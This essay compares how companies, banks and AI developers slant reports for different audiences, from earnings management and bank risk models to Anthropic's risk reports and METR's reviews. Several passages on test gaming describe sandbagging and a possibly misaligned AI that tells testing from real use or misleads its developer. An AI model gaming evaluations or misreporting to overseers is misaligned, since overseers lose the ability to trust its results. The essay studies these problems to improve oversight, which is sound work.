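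There is little evidence on how often real senders behave as the model predicts. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes research outside the laboratory as sparse, and derives two conditions that a set of observed decisions must satisfy if a sender like the one in the model influenced them. For now, the model is more useful for identifying which arrangements would allow manipulation than for estimating how much of it occurs.

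### Tests that a developer can game

A developer that runs exactly the test it announced may still be able to manipulate what is being tested. Some carmakers installed software that reduced emissions only during official tests. An AI developer could train a model on the test questions or submit a customised version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines how a regulator should design a test when it expects such manipulation.

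Suppose a model's true safety margin is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the regulator wants to approve only models at 0 or above. The developer gains 1 from approval and loses 2 for each unit by which it inflates the measured margin. If the pass mark is 0, a developer whose model has a true margin between −0.5 and 0 can profitably inflate its result to 0, so many unsafe models pass.

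If the regulator raises the pass mark to 0.5, a developer whose true margin is −0.1 would have to spend 1.2 to reach it, which is more than approval is worth. A developer whose true margin is 0.1 would spend 0.8 and pass. Every safe model then passes and every unsafe one fails, although all the models between 0 and 0.5 pass by gaming the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*. The regulator would do worse if it insisted on an honest result from everyone.

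Raising the pass mark isn't enough when gaming is cheap. If inflating the margin costs only 0.8 per unit, a developer at −0.2 can profitably reach the highest possible mark, 1. The regulator's best test keeps the mark at 1 but also approves some unsafe models at random, just often enough that their developers gain nothing by gaming. A developer at −0.1 would have to spend 0.88 to reach the mark, so the test approves its model 12% of the time without any gaming. A safety regulator would find this a strange rule to defend in public, but without it that developer would game the test and always pass.

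If gaming a test takes no effort, the regulator learns nothing from the results unless it can detect the gaming. A regulator that can detect it can mark results down in proportion to how much the developer has inflated them. The test then needs more grades than pass and fail, so that a developer who games it slightly loses a little credibility. Detection helps most when gaming takes little effort, as training a model on published test questions probably does.

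Keeping a test's questions secret also makes it harder to game, but this may not be enough. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates interactions among developers, evaluators, regulators and others. In the simulation, withholding a benchmark's questions did not always narrow the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction with them. The paper uses simulation because formal game theory becomes intractable with many different actors, which is also a reason to treat examples with two audiences as simplifications.

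Developers may also deliberately understate a model's capabilities, for instance to avoid safety regulation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes this as *sandbagging*. A regulator could respond by requiring scores well below the level that would worry it.

The AI model may itself game the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI, in which a well-designed evaluation leaves the AI unable to tell whether it is being tested or is in real use. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies Bayesian persuasion with the AI as the sender and its user as the receiver. If a model can mislead its own developer in this way, the developer's evidence is wrong from the start, and even its most candid report will mislead every audience.

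*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes that when a developer knows more than its regulator, the developer should have to bet its own money on its model's safety. The regulator's tests would determine whether the bet paid off. A developer whose unreported tests had gone badly would then expect to lose money by applying for approval.

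## What accounting research found in company reports

Game theory predicts that a company will slant its reports to suit whoever reads them. Accounting researchers can test this because thousands of companies publish accounts every year under common rules, and later accounts show how accurate the earlier figures were. It is much harder to find out what a company knew when it reported, so in most studies researchers estimate what an ordinary report would have looked like and check whether the actual report differs in the company's favour.

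### Profit that hasn't arrived as cash

A manufacturer that ships $7 million of goods in December and gets paid in February counts the sale in December's profit. The $7 million is an *accrual*, an adjustment that makes profit differ from the cash received. Other accruals spread the cost of a machine over its working life or allow for customers who will never pay. Accruals usually make profit a better guide to performance than cash, but they depend on judgement. A manager who expects 2% of customers to default reports a higher profit than one who expects 5%, and both may be within the rules.

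Researchers call accruals *discretionary* if ordinary business conditions don't explain them. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, introduced the standard way to estimate them:

TAₜ/Aₜ₋₁ = α(1/Aₜ₋₁) + β₁(ΔREVₜ/Aₜ₋₁) + β₂(PPEₜ/Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

TA is the company's total accruals in year t, A is its total assets a year earlier, ΔREV is its revenue growth, and PPE is the value of its plant and equipment. Growing companies usually have more unpaid invoices, so β₁ tends to be positive. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, so β₂ tends to be negative. Jones estimated the coefficients from each company's earlier years. The remainder, ε, is the discretionary part.

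Suppose a company with $100 million in assets reports a profit of $9 million but takes in $5 million in cash, so its accruals are $4 million. Its revenue grew by $20 million and it owns $50 million of plant. If α is 0, β₁ is 0.10 and β₂ is −0.06, its expected accruals are 0.10 × 20 − 0.06 × 50 = −$1 million. Its actual accruals are $5 million higher than expected, and this difference is its discretionary accruals, which make up more than half of the reported profit.

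This $5 million counts as discretionary only because the model doesn't predict it. Perhaps the company won some large customers who pay late. The model can also miss manipulation, because booking sales too early raises revenue growth, which raises the expected accruals. Many later researchers therefore subtract the growth in unpaid invoices from the growth in revenue. If customers still owe $12 million of the extra $20 million, the expected accruals fall to −$2.2 million and the discretionary part rises to $6.2 million. But researchers who make this correction treat all growth in unpaid sales as suspicious, even when the sales are legitimate.

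Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, found that models of this type seldom detect manipulation worth 1% to 5% of a company's assets, and that they raise too many false alarms about companies that are doing unusually well or badly. A larger sample makes small manipulation easier to detect. If the model's typical error for one company is 10% of assets, nobody could spot the $5 million above, but the average over 400 such companies would have an error of about 0.5%. The larger sample doesn't reduce the false alarms, because companies that ask for tariffs are often doing unusually badly and companies that sell new shares are often doing unusually well, and the model makes the same mistake about each company in the group.

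*Discretionary-Accruals Models and Audit Qualifications* (2000) compares six alternative models of discretionary accruals, the simplest of which treats all of a company's accruals as discretionary. The models that compared a company with others in its industry did best at identifying companies whose auditors had objected to their accounts.

### Looking poor to the government

American producers seeking protection from imports must persuade the US International Trade Commission that imports have seriously harmed their industry, and low profits help their case. Jones studied 23 companies in five industries, including cars, steel and footwear, that sought this protection in the 1980s. Their discretionary accruals lowered their reported profits, particularly in the year the commission completed its investigation. But a struggling company might honestly write down its unsold stock in the same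 year, and the model's false alarms occur with struggling companies.

A company under antitrust investigation also has reason to look less profitable, since high profits can suggest a monopoly. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* reports lower discretionary accruals in the years of an investigation. Matched companies not under investigation showed no such change, so a general downturn is an unlikely explanation.

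Investors see the same accounts as the government, so a company that looks poor to officials also looks poor to them. In *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang studied companies that had complained to the European Union about unfairly cheap imports. The companies lowered their reported profits around these cases, but did so less if they were raising money from shareholders or lenders. Understatement was also stronger among private companies, which have no share price to protect, according to Smith School of Business' *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*.

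This resembles Farrell and Gibbons's result about public claims, in which a second audience with opposite wishes makes a sender more honest. Here, the second audience reduced the understatement but did not end it. Godsell and colleagues found more understatement when the complaint concerned a country that could retaliate because it bought a lot from the company's own country. Officials may want stronger evidence of harm before they risk a trade dispute, which would give the company more reason to exaggerate the harm.

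### Looking profitable to investors

A company selling shares to the public for the first time wants to look as profitable as it can. Investors know little about it, and its prospectus may contain only one to three years of accounts. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, divided about 1,650 such companies into four equal groups by their discretionary accruals in the year of the offering. They estimated normal accruals from other companies in the same industry and year, excluding any that had recently sold shares.

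Over the next three years, shares in the group with the highest discretionary accruals returned about 20 percentage points less than shares in the group with the lowest, and as much as 30 points less under some methods of measuring returns. Teoh and colleagues measured returns from three to six months after the end of the financial year, when investors could already have read the accounts. If investors had fully allowed for the accruals, the accounts would not have predicted which shares would do badly.

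Most of the companies probably stayed within the law. Of 485 that went public between 1980 and 1985, only six appeared on a list of 159 companies that the US securities regulator had caught breaking its reporting rules. The regulator won't have caught everyone, but managers have wide discretion to choose optimistic figures within the rules. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove intent. Managers may have sincerely expected strong performance to last, or may have chosen to sell shares when accruals happened to be high.

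Other results from the same period fit the less innocent reading. In *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?* (1998), Teoh, Wong and Rao found that unusually high accruals in the year of the offering were followed by unusually low accruals and poor profits, as one would expect if companies had reported later years' profit early. *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings* (1998), by Teoh, Welch and Wong, found a similar pattern in share prices when companies already on the stock market sold more shares.

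The most damaging objection is that the accruals may not have been discretionary. Ball and Shivakumar (2008), in *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings*, point out that a company that has just raised money will spend some of it on inventory and on credit for its customers. Both count as accruals, and a model based on revenue growth may misclassify them as discretionary. This error would not explain why the shares did badly afterwards, but investors could also have been disappointed by companies that expanded too fast.

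Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, charted the profits of many US companies, each as a share of the company's market value. This method did not require estimating any one company's normal accruals. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than a smooth curve through the rest of the chart would predict. Suppose the curve predicts 100 small losses, but only 60 appear. If the other 40 companies all ended up with small profits, then 40% of the companies heading for a small loss did something to avoid it. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated the actual share at 30% to 44%.

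Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argue that researchers can create this pattern by the way they draw the chart. Suppose 100 companies lose one cent a share and 100 earn one cent. Investors value the first group at 50 cents a share and the second at $2. Dividing earnings by share price gives −2% for the first group and +0.5% for the second. A chart with columns 1% wide then shows 100 companies just above zero and none just below, although no company has manipulated its earnings. A sample that leaves out more loss-making companies than profitable ones can have the same effect.

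Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) reject this explanation. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* also rejects it, using reported earnings per share in matched pairs of companies, which avoids both problems. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management*, published in 2023, uses a different statistical test and also supports Burgstahler and Dichev. The shortage of small losses is probably real, but that doesn't mean accountants produced it. In *Management by the Numbers*, Hemmer and Labro (2019) model managers who report truthfully but use each year's figures to decide what the company does next. Such decisions can also affect the shape of the chart. A company heading for a small loss could also turn it into a profit by delaying an advertising campaign, and every figure in its accounts would still be correct.

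### What executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to keep profits smooth. Most said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the profit that analysts expected that quarter. They preferred such sacrifices to accounting adjustments that the rules allowed.

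Adjusting the accounts changes only the report, while cancelling a project also changes the company. This difference would matter for AI safety too. A developer that loosens its definition of a leak gets a better score without changing the model. A developer that spends a month fixing the exact attacks in a well-known test does change the model, but it may have neglected more dangerous weaknesses that no test covers.

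The executives also tried not to set a disclosure precedent that would be hard to keep up. That is a reason to withhold even good news, since readers will ask what happened if a figure disappears the following year. Silence may therefore be slightly weaker evidence of bad news than the unravelling argument suggests.

Graham and colleagues' survey of executives found strong support for share-price motives but only modest support for the idea that companies adjust profits with governments in mind. This doesn't contradict Jones, because few companies are asking for tariffs at any given time, and a broad survey can easily miss a motive that is powerful for the few who have it.

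Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings Quality*, asked finance chiefs how common manipulation was at other companies, which is easier to answer honestly than a question about their own. The 169 who worked for listed companies estimated that about 20% of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period, typically by around 10% of earnings per share. They thought about 40% of this manipulation made profits look lower, which a company might do to save some profit for a worse year. These are informed guesses, but if they are roughly right, a study that looks only for inflated profits would miss much of the manipulation.

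### One borrower, an estimate and a price

Each of these companies published one set of accounts for everybody. Banks are a better place to look for a company giving two audiences different impressions of the same evidence.

A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, or *capital*, which absorbs the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. The bank gave this estimate to its supervisors. It used the same evidence to set the borrower's interest rate, which the supervisors did not see.

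Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied 45 German banks that adopted the new system. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, over several years, so two banks could be lending to the same company while only one used its estimate of the company's default risk to set its capital. Both banks were estimating the same risk, because loan contracts generally put a company that defaults on one loan in default on all of them.

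For the same company in the same year, estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank needed. For an unsecured loan of €100 million with the median estimated default risk of 0.38%, the bank needed €5.19 million of capital. Correcting the estimate would have raised that to between €5.85 million and €6.09 million. The averages for all loans from these banks between 2008 and 2012 show the same pattern.

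| | Estimate sets the bank's capital | Estimate doesn't yet set it |
|---|---|---|
| Average default risk reported to supervisors | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Borrowers that defaulted, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The first column has lower reported risk but more defaults and higher interest rates. Rates were higher even for the same company in the same year. If the banks had believed their low estimates, they would have had little reason to charge more. Behn and colleagues inferred the interest rates from repayment patterns and companies' accounts, which was possible for only 11,759 yearly loan observations. Their results on default risk also held in this smaller sample.

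The banks underestimated defaults mainly on new loans. They didn't simply lower their estimates when a group of loans moved to the new system, which supervisors might have noticed. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks ignored unfavourable information that was a matter of judgement, such as doubts about a borrower's managers. They don't accuse the banks of fraud. Leaving out such doubts is selection, and an outsider who checked the borrower's accounts would find nothing wrong with the figures.

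The evidence points against two innocent explanations. One is that borrowers tend to get loans from whichever bank is most optimistic about them, so banks accidentally underestimate the risk of the loans they make. But an optimistic bank should charge a lower interest rate, and these banks charged a higher one. The other is that supervisors made banks keep using outdated models, while the banks were free to adjust their prices. In that case, the gap between reported risk and actual losses should have been smaller at banks with more discretion. Behn and colleagues found that it was larger at banks that estimated more of the inputs themselves, although they had too little data to test this as strictly as their main results.

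The underestimates were most extreme for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the default rate was only about 1.2 times what the banks had reported. Honest mistakes would produce some of this pattern, because a loan whose risk is underestimated by accident is more likely to end up in the lowest group. But honest mistakes should roughly cancel out over all the loans, and the banks' errors did not. If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

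Although the models made almost every borrower look too safe, they were somewhat better than the models awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. Similarly, a developer's safety tests could reliably show which of two of its models is more dangerous without reliably showing how dangerous either one is.

In their later review of the research, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that large banks often used their freedom over their models to reduce their capital. They favour simpler limits, such as a minimum amount of capital for a bank's total lending, however safe the bank says its loans are. Such limits are harder to game, but if a bank needs as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, it has a reason to make the risky loan and earn more interest. This drawback led regulators to adopt the models.

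### Several banks, one loan

In the United States, groups of banks often share a large loan. Each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk to regulators, who can therefore compare estimates for the same borrower at the same time. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013 and measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the loan.

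One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Accidental differences would have averaged out over thousands of loans. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default risk were about 0.07 percentage points lower. The gap between a weak bank's estimates and a strong bank's could reach a full percentage point. Lowering an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% would reduce the capital needed for a typical loan by about a sixth.

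Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, because banks with little capital might simply have more optimistic managers. They still found that a bank's estimates were lower when it had less capital. The relationship was stronger for borrowers without publicly traded shares, about whom outsiders know less and banks have more freedom to choose a convenient figure. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, so these banks seem to have set rates using information that they left out of their reports to regulators. Plosser and Santos reach the same conclusions in the published version of the study.

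Their method can't show which bank was right, only that the disagreements between banks favored those short of capital. Behn and colleagues, who could compare estimates with actual defaults, also found that banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same borrower.

Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting on safe loans, while Plosser and Santos found that weak banks shaded their estimates most on risky loans. Both explain their results by the fact that, under the capital rules, lowering a risk estimate by a given amount saves more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues reason that banks underreport most where it saves the most capital, and Plosser and Santos reason that a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save as much. Some of the disagreement is only about units, because cutting an estimate by one-tenth lowers it by 0.05 percentage points if the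 risk is 0.5% and by 0.5 points if it is 5%. Still, because the motive to save capital could explain either result, neither is much evidence for it. The link between underreporting and banks' capital is much better evidence, since the opposite link would have counted against both studies.

### Tone, long sentences and home-made profit figures

Companies also choose the words that go with their figures. In *Tone Management*, Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014) measured how positive the language was in companies' annual results announcements, then estimated how positive it should have been given each company's performance, risk and complexity. The difference is *abnormal tone*, a measure of language analogous to discretionary accruals in reported profits.

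Companies with unusually cheerful announcements went on to have lower profits and cash flows. Their share prices rose on the announcement and fell over the next two quarters, so investors seem to have believed the words at first. The tone also depended on what the company had to gain. It was more positive than the figures justified before companies sold shares or took over other companies, and less positive around the time they granted share options to executives, who benefit from a low share price on the grant date. Sincere optimism alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have to fade whenever executives were about to receive options.

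The evidence on readability is more ambiguous. Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, used a measure called the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A report with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 18, which supposedly means a reader needs 18 years of education to follow it easily. Li found that companies with lower profits wrote longer reports that were harder to read. Among profitable companies, those with readable reports also had longer-lasting profits.

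Companies may have been hiding bad news in difficult prose, but bad news can also be harder to explain, and the Fog index can't distinguish between the two. A company that has had a good year can say that it sold more shoes. One that has closed a factory must explain the redundancy costs, the fall in the value of its machines and the effect on its taxes. Long words such as "redundancy" raise its Fog score even if it is only being thorough.

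Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, found a way to separate the two explanations of Li's result, using managers' conference calls with financial analysts. Analysts have no reason to obscure the company's business, so the complexity of their language gives some idea of how complicated the subject is. Complexity in the managers' language that matched the subject was associated with better-informed investors, and the excess was associated with worse-informed ones. Both explanations seem to be partly right. A reader of a safety report could similarly compare its language with how outside specialists describe the same test.

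A company that dislikes its official profit can also publish a *non-GAAP measure*, a performance figure that it defines for itself, outside the accounting standards (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP). Suppose a company makes an official loss of $10 million after paying $25 million in shares to its staff and $15 million to close an office. If it leaves out both costs, it can announce an "adjusted profit" of $30 million.

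Some companies report an adjusted profit that leaves out costs they describe as exceptional. This can help investors predict next year's profit, because they should probably ignore a cost that won't recur, such as closing an office, but not one that will, such as wages. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) found that companies that left out more costs had less cash coming in later, and that investors didn't fully allow for this. The costs were less exceptional than the companies had implied. Investors can check whether a company also leaves out windfalls, such as the profit from selling a building, because US rules now require companies to reconcile the adjusted figure with the official one. If a company removes only one-off costs, its adjusted figure will be too high on average.

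### What carries over to safety evidence

AI developers can also define their own measures, but they have no official figure to compare them with. One developer may count an attack as successful when the model opens a confidential file, and another only when the file leaves the company. To build something like the Jones model for leaks, researchers would have to know the normal leak rate for a model with given abilities, and they can't work that out from a few dozen system cards that use different definitions. Burgstahler and Dichev's method would be equally hard to copy. If regulators set a limit of 2%, developers might well report many leak rates of 1.9% and few of 2.1%, but researchers would need hundreds of comparable results to be sure.

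Plosser and Santos's method would be easier to copy, because it needs only several reports on the same thing. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator run the same test on ten models, and the developer reports the lower leak rate every time. If each were equally likely to get the lower figure, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The developer may have a good explanation, such as knowing better how to set up its own models. It would be harder to explain a gap that was largest for models awaiting a regulator's approval.

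Behn and colleagues' use of interest rates suggests looking at what a developer does when it bears the risk itself. If it tells customers that leaks are very unlikely but doesn't give the same model access to its own confidential files, customers should ask why and be able to find out before they rely on the claim. The reason may be innocent, since the developer's files could be far more attractive to attackers.

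Auditors check company accounts, but even experienced auditors with detailed rules leave many attempts to manage profits uncorrected. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, collected auditors' recollections of 515 such attempts by clients. The auditors required a correction in only 44% of them. In some of the other cases, they couldn't prove that the client was wrong. A safety auditor with no agreed definition of a successful attack would have this problem more often.

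The biggest difference is that exaggerated profits tend to affect a company's later results. If it counts January's sales in December, it has fewer left to count in January. Bank loans also end in repayment or default, so estimates of their risk can be checked. For 51,000 loans, roughly the number covered by the German banks' new system in 2008, an average default risk of 1.8% implies about 920 defaults. At 2.1%, the lowest actual rate in any of the five years, there would be about 1,070. Leaks from AI models may be common enough for a similar check, if customers notice them and someone keeps count, but catastrophes are too rare.

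Even plentiful data on outcomes is of little use if nobody combines it. German supervisors had approved the banks' models and could have seen the defaults, but they examined hundreds of models one at a time and had no information on interest rates. Behn and colleagues found the pattern by pooling loan data from all 45 banks.

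## How AI developers' safety reports differ by audience

Behn and colleagues compared the risks banks reported to supervisors with the interest rates the banks charged, and found that the banks reported lower risks than they seemed to believe. Outsiders can seldom make such a comparison for an AI developer, since they see only what it publishes. The best-documented exception is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company published a redacted version in August and gave a fuller one to METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

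### Close to 2, or less than 2

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which could bring dangerous models before anyone is ready for them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

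In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

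The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out how uncertain that guess was. Suppose a regulator would put the chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold at 10% after reading "not yet" and at 40% after reading the private wording. If missing a real crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should demand more safeguards whenever the chance is above 25%. It would then demand them after reading the private wording but not the public wording, so the difference would fail the earlier test. A customer who wanted the model to sort invoices would probably make the same decision after reading either.

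In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public version of the report gave the right answer on whether the current models were about to cause a disaster, but readers who wanted time to prepare for faster progress needed the private version.

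The public version was not entirely reassuring about acceleration either. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the same report shows capabilities growing faster than linearly.

The phrase "a factor of 2" causes some of the confusion because it can refer to different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased the public claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas the threshold compares progress with an earlier period. METR later judged that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and without AI it would be 1.2. The new pace is therefore double the old one but only about 1.7 times what it would be without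 AI. A developer could truthfully report a factor of 2 to one audience and 1.7 to another.

Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since its previous risk report. The new wording took effect in July, the month the August report's coverage ended. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects any leading developer that crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find some other way around it. A threshold protects outsiders less if the developer can change it around the time of the measurement.

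### What METR saw and its readers did not

METR had access to much more than the private report. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, examined data on how Anthropic trained its models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic then allowed METR to publish its main conclusions. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

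The part that METR could publish rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of how much faster scores have risen since October 2025:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
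| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged the factor to be about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

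A reader with only the published numbers could therefore reasonably doubt that progress had doubled. METR was more confident partly because it had evidence it could not show. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. The redactions made an alarming conclusion harder to support, so readers could come away with quite different beliefs depending on whether they trusted METR.

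Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR had already noted in its assessment that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

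In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it cut commercially sensitive passages when the public benefit of publishing them was too small to justify disclosure. Anthropic makes that judgement itself, although it benefits from the secrecy, but it asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic could have redacted METR's finding that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it let METR publish the finding in November. Perhaps Anthropic would have considered the same statement more sensitive in August, when competitors could have learned from it how much AI was helping. But it seems unlikely that they could have learned how to copy the result from the word "plausible".

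Not every part of the August report produced such a gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also worked from the internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model and found the report's evidence generally clear. The dispute over research speed therefore does not show that Anthropic's public reports were unreliable throughout.

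### Unreleased models and faster employees

The public can also get a different impression because it sees only the models that developers release. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at these could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails when internal models are included. When a developer keeps a model for its own use, outsiders therefore have less data for judging its rate of progress, even if the developer has a good reason not to release the model.

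Anthropic disclosed one such model, "Model 2", in its public August report, and published two comparisons of it with Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the capabilities index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3%. A developer could quote the first comparison to calm a regulator or the second to impress investors.

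Employees' own impressions give an even larger number. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra explains why with a simple model. Better methods are only one source of more capable models, since developers also use more computing power. To double overall progress, AI might have to make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

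improvement in methods ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power)

With computing power unchanged, making models improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company could honestly say in the same month that its staff work 12 times faster and that its models improve twice as fast.

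Even a disclosure in the public version may not reach the public. The August report ran to 186 pages, and most people learned about it from the press. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that most coverage missed a more serious disclosure in the public report. For about eleven months, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors.

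Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting in the same report that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and had let unmonitored AI agents use sensitive resources. He had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all, though he adds that this assumes it did not silently leave out the worst. These disclosures make it harder to believe that Anthropic removes whatever looks bad, but they don't explain why it worded one particular estimate as it did.

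### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, shows how a result can become more reassuring from one document to the next. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

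In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the model's system card, it reported that five of the 16 participants had at first given an answer other than "unlikely", and that it had contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR then learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

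In the original version of its May review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written in anticipation of Anthropic's correction, suggests a more accurate summary: one participant did not answer directly, and after the follow-up the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

Correcting the count doesn't make the survey much stronger, because "unlikely" covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If 15 employees had each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, all of them would have ticked "unlikely", the most reassuring option. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

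The follow-up could also bias the result, because Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied more risk. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think the threshold is met, and a quarter of each group misread the question. One of the 4 then mistakenly says "no" and 3 of the other 12 mistakenly say "yes", which makes 6 "yes" answers. If the company questions only those 6, it corrects the 3 mistaken ones but misses the mistaken "no", so it ends up with 3. Questioning everybody would have given the right answer of 4. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-ups and had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

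The survey's wording may also have influenced the employees who were Anthropic's source of evidence, before the company reported anything to outsiders. Anthropic told them that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and labelled the key table with a reference to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

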